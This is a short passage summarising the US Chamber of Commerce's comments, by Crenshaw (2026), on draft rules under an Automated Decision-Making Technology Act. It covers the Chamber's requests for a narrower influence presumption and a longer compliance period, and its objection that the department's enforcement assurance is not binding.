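Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to parts of the October draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber wanted a narrower presumption about when a system has materially influenced a decision. The German courts disagreed over much the same point. The Chamber also asked for at least a year to comply. The department offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw complained that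 this statement was not binding. It also has a drawback for applicants, because a bank that sends out careless reasons in good faith would be a low priority for enforcement.
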